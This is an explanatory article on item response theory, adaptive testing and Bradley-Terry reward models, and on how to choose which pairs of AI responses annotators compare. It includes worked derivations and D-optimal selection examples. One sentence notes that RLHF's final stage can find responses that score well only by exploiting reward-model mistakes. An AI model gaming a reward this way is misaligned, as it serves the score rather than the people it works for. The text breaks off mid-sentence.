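# Item response theory and adaptive testing for eliciting human preferences for AI

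## Item response theory, adaptive tests and preference data

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that relate a person's answers on a test to traits of the person and properties of the questions. It belongs to psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and testing organisations use it to build examinations such as the SAT and the GRE. In an adaptive test, a computer uses one of these models to re-estimate the person's level after each answer and pick the next question to match.

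Developers of AI systems show people two responses from a language model, ask which is better, and train their systems on the choices. Each choice costs money and carries little information on its own, so researchers have begun to use methods from test theory to decide which pairs of responses to show and to describe the people who judge them.

Psychometricians call a single question an item and the person who answers it a respondent. A latent trait is a quantity, such as mathematical ability, that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain the answers.

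### Separating the pupil from the paper

Suppose two pupils take different mathematics tests of twenty items each. Anna gets 14 right on an easy test and Ben gets 10 right on a hard one. We cannot tell from the totals who is better at mathematics, because each total depends on both the pupil's ability and the test's difficulty.

Classical test theory, the older approach to measurement, splits a pupil's total score into a true score and an error. The true score is the average total the pupil would reach over endless repetitions of the same test with no memory of earlier attempts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, note that this approach suits people who all answered the same items but loses power when they answered different ones. They show that this is because a person's true score equals the sum of their chances of success on each item, so harder items lower a pupil's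 true score even if the pupil's ability hasn't changed.

Item response theory instead gives every pupil an ability and every item a difficulty on the same scale. Suppose all the items on Anna's paper have difficulty −1 and all those on Ben's have difficulty +1. Under the simplest of the models below, a pupil who answers 70 per cent of equally hard items correctly has an estimated ability 0.85 above the items' difficulty, and a pupil who answers half of them correctly has an estimated ability equal to it. Anna's estimated ability is therefore −0.15 and Ben's is +1, so Ben's is higher even though his total is lower.

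Calibration means estimating item parameters, such as difficulty, from the answers of many respondents before anyone uses the items to measure individuals. Calibrating two test papers on the same scale requires a link between them, such as shared items or two groups of pupils from the same population. Without a link, a hard paper taken by an average class could produce the same data as an average paper taken by a weak class. The scale also has no natural zero. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so analysts fix the scale by convention, usually by giving the trait a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

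### The one-, two- and three-parameter models

The standard models all use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.50 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.88 at x = 2. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), it gives 0.27 at x = −1.

The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), or Rasch model, reads

P(positive answer) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ (theta) is the respondent's trait level and b is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which a respondent has an even chance of a positive answer. The probability of a positive answer depends only on the gap between the two. A pupil one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73 per cent chance of answering it correctly, however hard the item is.

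The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance changes as the trait changes:

P(positive answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 2, a pupil one unit above the item's difficulty answers correctly 88 per cent of the time, and a pupil one unit below it 12 per cent. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent, so an answer to that item is much less useful for telling the two pupils apart.

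The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing parameter, c, for items that a respondent can get right by luck:

P(positive answer) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice item with four options, c might be 0.25, so a pupil who knows nothing would still succeed a quarter of the time. The parameter also slightly changes the meaning of difficulty, because the chance of success at θ = b is halfway between c and 1, or about 0.63 when c is 0.25. The "even chance" definition therefore holds only when guessing is ignored. The table gives the chance of a positive answer for three items that all have difficulty 0.

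| Item | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2PL, a = 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3PL, a = 1, c = 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the one-parameter model in 1960. The statistician Allan Birnbaum introduced the two- and three-parameter models in his chapters of a 1968 book by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. Lord, who worked at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, had set out much of the general theory in the early 1950s. By 1968 he was describing tests that a computer would tailor to each person.

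Item response models don't require items to have correct answers. A positive answer can be "agree" or "yes", and psychologists fit the same models to questionnaires on personality and on patients' own reports of their health. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) applied them to data labelling, treating the people who label training data as test takers and the labelling tasks as items, and inferring the true labels along with the models' parameters. On most of the six datasets, the estimated traits correlated highly with those from models that had access to the true labels. Unlike those labelling tasks, a choice between two decent answers to the same request often has no true label.

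### How an adaptive test runs

A fixed test gives every respondent the same items. Weiss and Sahin (2024) explain in *Computerized Adaptive Testing* that classical test construction favours items that about half the group gets right. Such a test measures average respondents precisely but does badly for anyone more than about one standard deviation from the mean. Strong respondents get nearly everything right and weak ones get nearly everything wrong, so their scores don't distinguish respondents within either group. Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test addressed this problem by adapting the questions to the child, and computerised adaptive testing automates that process.

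Adaptive testing starts with an item bank, a pool of items whose parameters the test-maker has already estimated and holds fixed during the test. Maintaining the bank requires a steady supply of answers. NCSBN, the council that runs the American nursing licence exam, gives each candidate at least 15 "tryout" items that do not count towards the score, and uses the answers to establish their difficulty.

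Next the computer needs a provisional estimate of the respondent's trait level. It has no answers yet, so it can start from a general assumption, for instance that trait levels follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate is then 0.

The computer then chooses an item. The classic rule is to choose the one with the greatest Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer lets us estimate an unknown parameter. Under the Rasch model, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate, which the respondent has roughly a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. An answer that the computer could have predicted with near certainty would hardly change the estimate.

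The computer updates its estimate of the respondent's trait level after each answer. Suppose the first item has difficulty 0 and the respondent gets it right. The computer combines the bell curve, its starting belief, with the Rasch model, and the most probable trait level rises from 0 to 0.40. It then looks for an item of difficulty 0.40. A second right answer would raise the estimate to 0.74, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.07. Without the starting belief, the estimate would go to infinity after the first right answer, because a higher trait level always makes a record with no mistakes more probable.

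The cycle of choosing and updating repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The Psychometrics Centre's *Whats' beyond Concerto* (2014), a set of workshop slides from Cambridge, describes rules that end the test after a fixed number of items, when the standard error of the estimate falls below a threshold, or when the test can place the respondent above or below a cut-off. The nursing exam uses a cut-off rule. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the exam's official explanation, the computer stops once there is 95 per cent certainty that the candidate's ability is clearly above or clearly below the passing standard. Candidates close to the standard continue to the maximum length and pass or fail on the final estimate alone. A separate rule applies to candidates who run out of time.

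Operational tests seldom follow the information rule strictly. They limit how often any one item appears, to keep it from leaking, and they balance topics, so some respondents receive an item slightly less informative than the best one in the bank.

Weiss and Sahin, who advocate adaptive testing, cite studies over more than fifty years in which adaptive tests cut length by at least half with no loss of precision. In their most dramatic example, an adaptive version of a 616-item psychiatric inventory needed 30 items on average, took 22 minutes instead of 115, and produced scores that correlated 0.93 with those from the full version. An inventory that long has a lot of repetition to remove, so it is safer to expect a halving. All of these results come from settings with a calibrated item bank, which the makers of preference data rarely have.

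### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models on human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method from a statistician's point of view and describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores any response to any prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

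The second stage uses comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Qualities such as tone or politeness are also hard to capture in a single example answer. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, someone asks who the South African president is. One model outputs "Jacob Zuma". The person prefers another model's response, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one record.

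In this setting an item is usually a prompt with two responses to compare. The respondent may be an annotator, whose judgments train a reward model meant to serve other people, or a user, whose own taste the system is designed to learn.

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model sets

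P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

This is the same curve as in the Rasch model, with a second response's score in place of the item's difficulty. A response that scores one point more than its rival wins 73 per cent of the time. As with ability and difficulty, only the difference matters, so raising both scores by ten leaves the probability of winning unchanged.

Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is −log σ(r of the preferred response − r of the other). This is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. A larger penalty produces a larger correction. After many thousands of records, the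 scores come to predict which of two unseen responses people would choose.

Flaws in the reward model matter because the last stage searches for high-scoring responses, including those that score well only by exploiting a mistake. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but its derivation also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the formula the predominant approach and point out that real preferences may not follow it, in which case it is unclear what the learned scores represent. The formula also ignores differences between annotators, since it has a term for each response but none for the person judging.

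### What a human judgment costs

The price of human preference data varies considerably. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a series of reward models, says one human-annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than twenty annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) arrive at $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing the reported crowdworker bill of one 2022 project by the size of its dataset, so their figure is a rough estimate of what a similar collection would cost. Commercial vendors sell data in large contracts. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks.

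Lambert describes another problem that school tests mostly don't have. Developers want comparisons between responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write and older comparisons fit the new model less well. An examination board can reuse a good item for years, but a pair of responses starts to become less useful when the next version of the model arrives.

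The obvious alternative is to let another AI model do the judging. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, a synthetic comparison cost one to two cents, including writing the conversation. They trained three open models on human or synthetic data for the same money and had an AI judge rate the results. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. On general helpfulness, synthetic data levelled off within a few hundred dollars, and human data overtook it for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarisation, human data never caught up.

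These results weaken the case for buying ordinary human comparisons in bulk more than the case for choosing comparisons well, which they may even strengthen. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement, whereas human effort covering only a couple of per cent of the final pool accounted for most of the gains. Learning one user's taste also still requires asking that user, and the user's patience limits the number of questions more than the budget does.

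Human answers are also noisy. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its authors independently judged the same 50 pairs for each task and agreed on 80 per cent of the helpfulness pairs and 60 per cent of the summaries. Random answers would agree about 50 per cent of the time. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but this much disagreement means that a single answer is weak evidence, and some of the apparent noise could be real differences between people.

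### What the models assume

Adaptive tests use a model to reduce the number of questions, so the savings depend on how well the model's assumptions hold. The Psychometrics Centre lists unidimensionality, local independence and monotonicity as assumptions of the classical models. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, add that the trait must stay constant during the test. Comparing respondents also requires items that work the same way for everyone.

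- Unidimensionality: one latent trait accounts for the systematic differences in people's answers.
- Local independence: among respondents with the same trait level, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another.
- Monotonicity: the chance of a positive answer never falls as the trait level rises.
- Items that mean the same to everyone: respondents with the same trait level have the same chance of a positive answer whatever group they belong to, and psychometricians speak of differential item functioning when they do not, as when a reading passage covers a subject that boys or girls know better.
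- A stable trait: the respondent's trait level stays the same from the first item to the last.

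## What plays the part of item, respondent and trait

Unlike a school test, a comparison between two AI responses has no answer key, so anyone applying item response theory has to decide what counts as a positive answer and whose trait explains it.

The mathematics does not determine what counts as the item, respondent or trait. Nguyen and Zhang, in *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory*, use the same Rasch formula for a student who solves a problem and a user who likes a film. Researchers studying AI responses can estimate the quality of each response, how well annotators detect a shared ranking, or what individual users like.

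| | Quality model | Ability model | Taste model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries a trait | Each response | Each annotator | Each user |
| Why people disagree | Chance | Some see the shared ranking more clearly | They want different things |
| What the data estimate | One score per response | Scores, plus one ability per annotator | Several weights per user |

### Quality, ability and taste

The quality model is the Bradley-Terry model as most developers of reward models use it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that standard RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons and so assumes that everyone has the same preferences. If two annotators disagree about a pair, the model can represent the disagreement only as chance.

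In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) describe how such a comparison can be seen as giving one response a test whose difficulty equals the strength of the other. The first response is then the pupil, its rival is the exam question, and the annotator records the result.

The ability model keeps a single ranking but lets annotators differ in how reliably they follow it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, apply it to arenas, where people compare answers from two AI models and the scores belong to the models. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores and θ is the annotator's ability, then

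P(first preferred to second) = σ(θ(R₁ − R₂))

When the first model's score is one point higher, an annotator with ability 2 prefers its answer 88 per cent of the time, and one with ability 0.5 does so 62 per cent of the time. An annotator with ability 0 chooses at random, and one with ability −1 prefers the better model's answer only 27 per cent of the time. Ability corresponds to discrimination in the two-parameter model, except that it belongs to the person instead of the item. The gap between the scores determines how easy the comparison is.

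Wullschleger and colleagues include ability in a different way. Their simplest version is the Rasch model, with the true label as the positive answer. This fits awkwardly with a choice between two options, because under the model an annotator whose ability is two points below an item's difficulty should be right only 12 per cent of the time, while blind guessing would be right half the time. Adding a guessing parameter of about 0.5 would fix this.

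In the taste model, each user gives weights to features of a response, such as brevity or warmth, and the reward is the weighted sum. Suppose the first response in a pair scores one point higher on brevity and one point lower on warmth. A user who gives brevity a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1 values the first response 2 − 1 = 1 point more than the second, and prefers it 73 per cent of the time. Another user, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, values it one point less and prefers it 27 per cent of the time. Neither user is mistaken, because the pair tests taste, and only the difference between its two responses on each feature matters.

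Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, writes a fuller version in which each response also has a quality that everyone values equally:

P(first preferred to second) = σ(u · (v₁ − v₂) + z₁ − z₂)

Here u is the list of the user's weights, v₁ and v₂ are the features of the two responses, and z₁ and z₂ are their shared qualities. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching feature difference and adding the results. If all the weights are zero, only the shared qualities remain and the formula becomes the quality model.

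All three differ from the use of item response theory to score AI models on benchmarks, where the AI model is the respondent, the benchmark questions are the items and there is an answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* covers that use at length.

### From the Rasch model to Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the Rasch model, even though only the Rasch model has a term for the person. Andrich worked through the connection in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978).

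Suppose an annotator approves or rejects each of two responses separately. Approval is the positive answer. The annotator's trait θ is a general readiness to approve, which corresponds to ability in a school test, and b₁ and b₂ measure how hard it is for each response to get approval.

1. Write out the Rasch probabilities. The chance of approving the first response is e^(θ − b₁) / (1 + e^(θ − b₁)), and the chance of rejecting it is 1 / (1 + e^(θ − b₁)). The second response has the same formulas with b₂.

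2. Multiply to get the chance of each mixed outcome. Let D stand for (1 + e^(θ − b₁))(1 + e^(θ − b₂)). Then

 P(approve only the first) = e^(θ − b₁) / D

 P(approve only the second) = e^(θ − b₂) / D

3. Divide the first line by the second. D cancels, and so does θ, which leaves odds of e^(b₂ − b₁).

4. Turn the odds into a probability. Among the cases in which the annotator approves exactly one response, the chance that it is the first is σ(b₂ − b₁).

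A response that easily wins approval has a low b, so we can define its score as r = −b. The result is then σ(r₁ − r₂), the Bradley-Terry formula.

The table works this out for three annotators, with b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1.

| Readiness to approve (θ) | Approves only the first | Approves only the second | Approves exactly one | Share in which it is the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.324 | 0.73 |
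| 1 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.500 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.73 |

The annotators differ greatly in how often they approve exactly one response. But when they do, each annotator approves the first response 73 per cent of the time.

Step 2 assumes local independence, because we can multiply the two probabilities only if the two verdicts are independent once θ is fixed. Von Davier makes the same assumption at this point in *Rasch Model*, and Rasch stated it along with the model. If seeing a brilliant first response makes an annotator harsher on the second, the product is wrong and the rest of the derivation doesn't follow.

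The cancellation also requires the two responses to have equal discrimination. Suppose the difficulties stay the same, but the first response has a discrimination of 2 and the second a discrimination of 1. The log-odds are now 2(θ − 0) − (θ − 1), or θ + 1. An annotator with θ = 1 favours the first response 88 per cent of the time, and one with θ = −1 favours it 50 per cent of the time, so the result again depends on the annotator.

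Real annotators usually give one choice and no separate verdicts. Some would have approved both responses or neither, and the derivation leaves those cases out. Andrich gives a second derivation of the same formula that includes them. Suppose a person's impression of a response is its value, minus a personal term, plus random noise. When the person compares two responses, the personal term cancels. The psychologist Louis Thurstone described such a term in 1927, when he noted that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both of two handwriting samples. Dependence between verdicts is therefore harmless when it comes from a mood that lifts both responses equally, but a liking for one particular response does not cancel. Andrich sets that case aside as less likely with test items, but with AI responses it is the main reason to use a taste model.

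Some evidence suggests that the two ways of asking agree in practice. Andrich discusses a 1978 study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough, who asked people from four communities about events that force changes in a person's life. They kept 51 items that fitted the Rasch model and worked alike in all four groups, then had two groups of students compare five of them in pairs. The scale values from the two methods matched once the researchers adjusted the zero point and the unit. The test favoured agreement because they had already removed the items that didn't fit.

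If the personal term cancels, annotators from different groups should produce the same score differences. Andrich recommends checking this with groups that differ systematically, because two random halves of one sample should agree even if the term doesn't cancel.

Because of this cancellation, a person's general leniency does not affect their choice between two responses, so comparison data cannot reveal it. An annotator's ability affects the choice only if it changes the effect of the score gap, as the multiplier in *am-ELO* does, and a user's taste must act differently on different responses.

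Both models also bring back an estimation problem that the cancellation avoids. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* explains that when analysts estimate a separate trait for every person along with the item parameters, each new person adds an unknown that only that person's answers help to estimate. Errors in the personal estimates then distort the item estimates. For the Rasch model, von Davier puts the bias at the order of I / (I − 1) for a test of I items, which is a factor of 2 for two items and about 1.05 for twenty. Asking each person more questions reduces the bias, but recruiting more people doesn't. Analysts can also assume a distribution for the personal traits and average over it.

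### What the data cannot fix

Sometimes different sets of parameters predict exactly the same choices. Collecting more data doesn't help, so the analyst has to add a convention or an assumption to choose between them. Which parameters cannot be determined from the data depends on the model.

Like abilities and difficulties in a school test, the scores have no natural zero. To set one, analysts can make the scores add up to zero, fix one response's score at zero, or use a prior centred on zero, which means starting from the belief that scores far from zero are unlikely. Because the zero is arbitrary, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so a response with a score of 4 isn't twice as good as one with a score of 2.

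The zero point of a reward model's scores can be set separately for each prompt. McGrane, in *Rasch analysis of comparative judgements*, gives the general condition that the comparisons must connect all the objects, or their relative positions remain undetermined. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links a poem to an answer about tax. A reward model may score the poem 3 and the tax answer 2, but adding 5 to the score of every answer to the tax prompt would not contradict any human choice. This matters when someone compares average scores across prompts, but not when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt.

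Scores aren't guaranteed to be finite just because comparisons connect all the responses. Hamilton and colleagues also require that, however we split the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. If a response has won all its comparisons, this condition fails, and the response's best-fitting score is infinite unless a prior keeps it finite.

The plain Bradley-Terry formula fixes the scale of its scores by defining a one-point lead as a 73 per cent chance of winning. The size of a point therefore depends on how consistently people choose. If careful annotators prefer one response to another 73 per cent of the time and hurried ones do so 62 per cent of the time, the gap between the responses is 1 point in the first group's data and 0.5 in the second's. Combining scores from the two groups would require rescaling one set.

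In the ability model the scale is again not fixed, because doubling all the scores and halving all the abilities leaves every product θ(R₁ − R₂) unchanged. *Am-ELO* fixes the scale by making the abilities add up to 1. The average ability is then 1 divided by the number of annotators, so the size of a score gap depends on how many people took part and means little on its own.

In a school test, the answer key establishes which end of the scale is good. *am-ELO* has no answer key, so its predictions stay the same if we reverse the model ranking and change the sign of every annotator's ability. The best model then becomes the worst, and reliable annotators become people who consistently choose the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues rule out one of the two solutions by requiring the abilities to add up to a positive number, which they justify by assuming that most annotators label responsibly.

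Wullschleger and colleagues find the same symmetry when the true labels are unknown. Swapping every true label and reversing the sign of all abilities and difficulties gives an equivalent one- or two-parameter model. They start the estimation from the majority vote and argue that a reversed solution is likely only if more than half the labels are wrong, in which case the data would be useless anyway. This defence is sensible for pictures of animals, because outside experts can confirm the species. Preferences have no such outside check, so the majority has to supply the answer key.

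**Rotation.** A taste model with several features can also be rewritten using mixtures of those features without changing its predictions. The user in our earlier example gives brevity a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1, and the pair differs by +1 on brevity and −1 on warmth, so the total is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. If we replace the two features with their sum and their difference, the pair differs by 0 on the sum and 2 on the difference. Changing the user's weights to 1.5 and 0.5 then gives the same total, 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The same conversion works for every user and every pair, so we can't tell from the choices whether people's tastes depend on brevity and warmth or on two mixtures of them.

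Shenfeld and colleagues state the general rule. If λ holds a user's weights and φ holds the features, then for any invertible matrix R

λᵀφ = (λᵀR⁻¹)(Rφ)

An invertible matrix is a conversion that we can undo. It may turn, stretch or tilt the axes, so "rotation" is shorthand for a larger family of changes. In the paper's experiments, the weights or the features tended to become very large, which harmed later performance. Training became more stable with a penalty on the squared size of the user weights. The penalty discourages extreme values but doesn't determine the direction of the axes, because a pure rotation leaves the length of every user's list of weights unchanged.

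Analysts need information from outside the choices to fix the direction. Psychometricians often declare in advance that certain items depend on only one of the traits. Developers can also choose the features beforehand, for example by training separate reward functions for helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. The weights then have a clear meaning, but the model will miss any taste that the chosen features don't cover.

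None of this affects predictions about which response a user will choose, but it becomes a problem when someone names the learned features or compares a user's weights from two separate training runs. Once a developer freezes the features, a new user's weights have a definite meaning relative to those features. Estimating those weights still requires comparisons that vary along every feature.

### Two tests of the word "ability"

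Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and two responses differ only in the year they give, 1989 or 1991. An annotator who prefers the 1991 response has made a mistake. We can establish this without consulting other annotators, and it would be true even if most of them had chosen 1991. People who know more recent history will tend to choose correctly, so it makes sense to say that annotators differ in their ability to judge this pair.

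Now suppose someone asks how to cancel a phone contract after their father's death. One response opens with condolences, and the other goes straight to the steps. Both give correct instructions. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the response with condolences, the ability model will probably rank it higher and treat the other 30 per cent as wrong. But there is no record to check which response is better, and some bereaved people would rather have just the steps. "Ability" here means agreement with the majority, and Wullschleger and colleagues warn that such estimates could be biased against annotators with valid minority views.

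An annotator's single ability score can mix the two cases. An annotator might judge ten factual pairs and ten tone pairs, each with a one-point gap in the shared ranking, and choose the higher-ranked response in nine of the factual pairs but only three of the tone pairs. Separate estimates of ability would be 2.20 for facts and −0.85 for tone, while a single estimate based on all 12 agreements out of 20 would be 0.41. In *am-ELO*, an annotator's ability also determines how strongly each of their choices affects the scores. This annotator's excellent factual judgements would therefore have less than a fifth of the influence they should, because the annotator prefers plain answers.

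The taste model handles the condolences better, since it gives this person a lower weight for that kind of warmth. In the Berlin Wall example, however, it cannot distinguish a user who picks 1991 by mistake from one who likes that answer, and a system that learns from such choices may give the user more wrong dates.

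## How much one comparison tells

In a school test, choosing items by Fisher information favours questions that the pupil has an even chance of getting right. The same mathematics leads to a different rule for pairs of AI responses, because the information also depends on how much the responses differ.

### The information in a Rasch item

Fisher information is the negative of the average curvature of an answer's log-probability as a function of the trait level. When it is high, only a narrow range of trait levels fits the answers well. For a Rasch item, let p = σ(θ − b), and let y be 1 for a positive answer and 0 for a negative one.

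1. The log-probability of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

2. Differentiate with respect to θ. The logistic function has slope p(1 − p), so the result simplifies to y − p.

3. Differentiate again, which gives −p(1 − p).

4. Reverse the sign and average over the two possible answers. Since y has dropped out, averaging changes nothing:

 I(θ) = p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a yes-or-no answer, equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². It therefore peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.16 at p = 0.8, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

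If local independence holds, the total information is the sum of the information from each item. Stanford's course gives the Cramér-Rao bound, under which the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than 1 divided by the total information. Twenty-five items that the pupil has a 50 per cent chance of getting right provide 6.25 units, so the standard error is at least 0.40. If the chance is 90 per cent, they provide 2.25 units, and the standard error is at least 0.67. It would take about 70 of these easier items to provide 6.25 units.

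In the two-parameter model, the information is a²p(1 − p). At even odds, an item with a discrimination of 2 therefore provides four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1.

### Pairs described by their features

In the taste model, a user's weights u apply to the difference x between the features of two responses. Leaving out the shared quality of the responses, the chance of preferring the first is p = σ(u · x). The derivation runs as before, except that each differentiation brings out a factor of x:

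I(u) = p(1 − p) xxᵀ

The matrix xxᵀ contains every product of two entries of x. With two features, brevity and warmth, its diagonal entries are x₁² and x₂², and the other two are both x₁x₂. If two responses are equally warm, x₂ is 0 and the answer carries no information about the user's weight for warmth. If they are identical, the whole matrix is zero. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, make the same observation about the model without features.

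Feature differences act as the discrimination parameter, so doubling the difference x would quadruple the information if the choice probability p stayed the same. But p usually changes too, because a bigger difference makes the choice easier to predict. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an easily predicted choice to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

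With one feature and a weight of 1, the information in a pair that differs by d is d²p(1 − p). It is 0.01 at d = 0.2, 0.20 at d = 1, 0.44 at d = 2.4 and 0.17 at d = 5. The best compromise is at about d = 2.4, where the user prefers the favoured response 92 per cent of the time, rather than at even odds. But to use this result directly, a developer would need to know the weight already and trust the logistic curve for large differences.

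### The D-optimal gain

When there are several weights to estimate, the information from each pair is a matrix, so we need to reduce it to a single number to rank the pairs. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the current estimate, which contains the variance of each weight and the covariances between them, and let Λ be its inverse, the precision matrix. Each answer adds information to Λ. D-optimal selection chooses the pair that increases the determinant of Λ the most, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights as much as possible.

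1. Write w for p(1 − p). The precision after the answer is approximately Λ + wxxᵀ.

2. Take out a factor of Λ, with I as the identity matrix:

 det(Λ + wxxᵀ) = det(Λ) · det(I + wΣxxᵀ)

3. Find the second determinant. The matrix I + wΣxxᵀ leaves every vector at right angles to x unchanged, and multiplies the vector Σx by 1 + wxᵀΣx. The determinant is therefore 1 + wxᵀΣx.

4. Take logarithms and subtract the starting value:

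 gain = log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx)

The term xᵀΣx is the variance of the predicted score gap between the two responses. A pair is useful when we are unsure about its score gap and the answer isn't nearly certain in advance.

The formula is also fast to compute. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, used a version of it to select from more than 100 million possible comparisons, with 400 features each, in under an hour. A straightforward implementation would have taken more than ten days.

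### Three pairs

Suppose a user's estimated weights are 0.69 for brevity and 0.64 for warmth, and Σ is the identity matrix, so each weight has a variance of 1 and the two errors are uncorrelated. We can ask about one of three pairs. (The exact probability for pair A is 0.53, which we round to 0.5.)

| Pair | Difference (brevity, warmth) | p | p(1 − p) | Variance of the score gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
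| A | (0.2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.49 |
| C | (0, 1.5) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.37 |

Pair A might be the same response with and without one short sentence. It has the even odds that designers of school tests look for, but the gain from one answer is about a fiftieth of that from pair B. We would need 64 answers to pair A to learn as much as from one answer to pair B.

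After the user answers B, the variance of the brevity weight falls from 1 to 1/1.64, or 0.61. If we hold p at 0.8, asking B again would gain log(1 + 0.16 × 4 × 0.61), or 0.33. Pair C still offers 0.37, so it is now the better choice. In practice the answer to B would also change the estimated weights, and therefore p, but each answer still makes similar questions less valuable.

We learn almost nothing from a near-tie between near-identical responses, but we can learn much more from one between very different responses. In a fourth pair, with a difference of (2, −2), one response is short and cool and the other is long and warm. Brevity and warmth nearly cancel, so p is 0.53, about the same as for pair A. But the variance of the score gap is 8, and the gain is 1.10, more than twice that of pair B. The user's answer would show which of the two qualities they value more.

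### A- and E-optimality

D-optimality is one of several ways to reduce a matrix to a single number. A-optimality minimises the sum of the weights' variances. In the example, that sum falls from 2 to 1.61 after pair B and to 1.69 after pair C, so B again comes first. E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the precision matrix, which is the precision in the direction where the estimate is least certain. The pairs tie on this criterion for the first question, because each leaves at least one direction as uncertain as before. After B, C scores higher than a repeat of B.

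Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality partly because, unlike A-optimality, it doesn't require inverting the information matrix. Another reason to prefer it is that choices alone don't determine the axes or units of the features, and A-optimality depends on the units. Suppose we measure brevity in units half as large. Pair B now differs by 4 units instead of 2, the user's brevity weight is halved, and the variance of that weight is a quarter of what it was. The predictions and D-optimal gains stay the same because the variance of each pair's score gap is unchanged. But pair B now reduces the sum of variances by only 0.10, against 0.31 for pair C, so A-optimality now selects pair C. This is a good reason to prefer D-optimality when a model has learned its features from data and their units are arbitrary.

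### Four rules for picking a pair

Researchers use several other rules, some of which sound like D-optimality but select different pairs.

Entropy sampling picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. If p is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response, the entropy of the answer is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1/2. The rule doesn't account for how far apart the responses are.

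The maximum-difference rule does the reverse and picks the pair with the largest predicted score gap. Shen and colleagues note that this can make sense when the goal is to find responses that earn high rewards. It is an inefficient way to learn the weights, because it tends to pick comparisons whose outcome we already expect.

Mutual information measures how much we expect an answer to reduce our uncertainty about the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged it into a form that is easier to compute:

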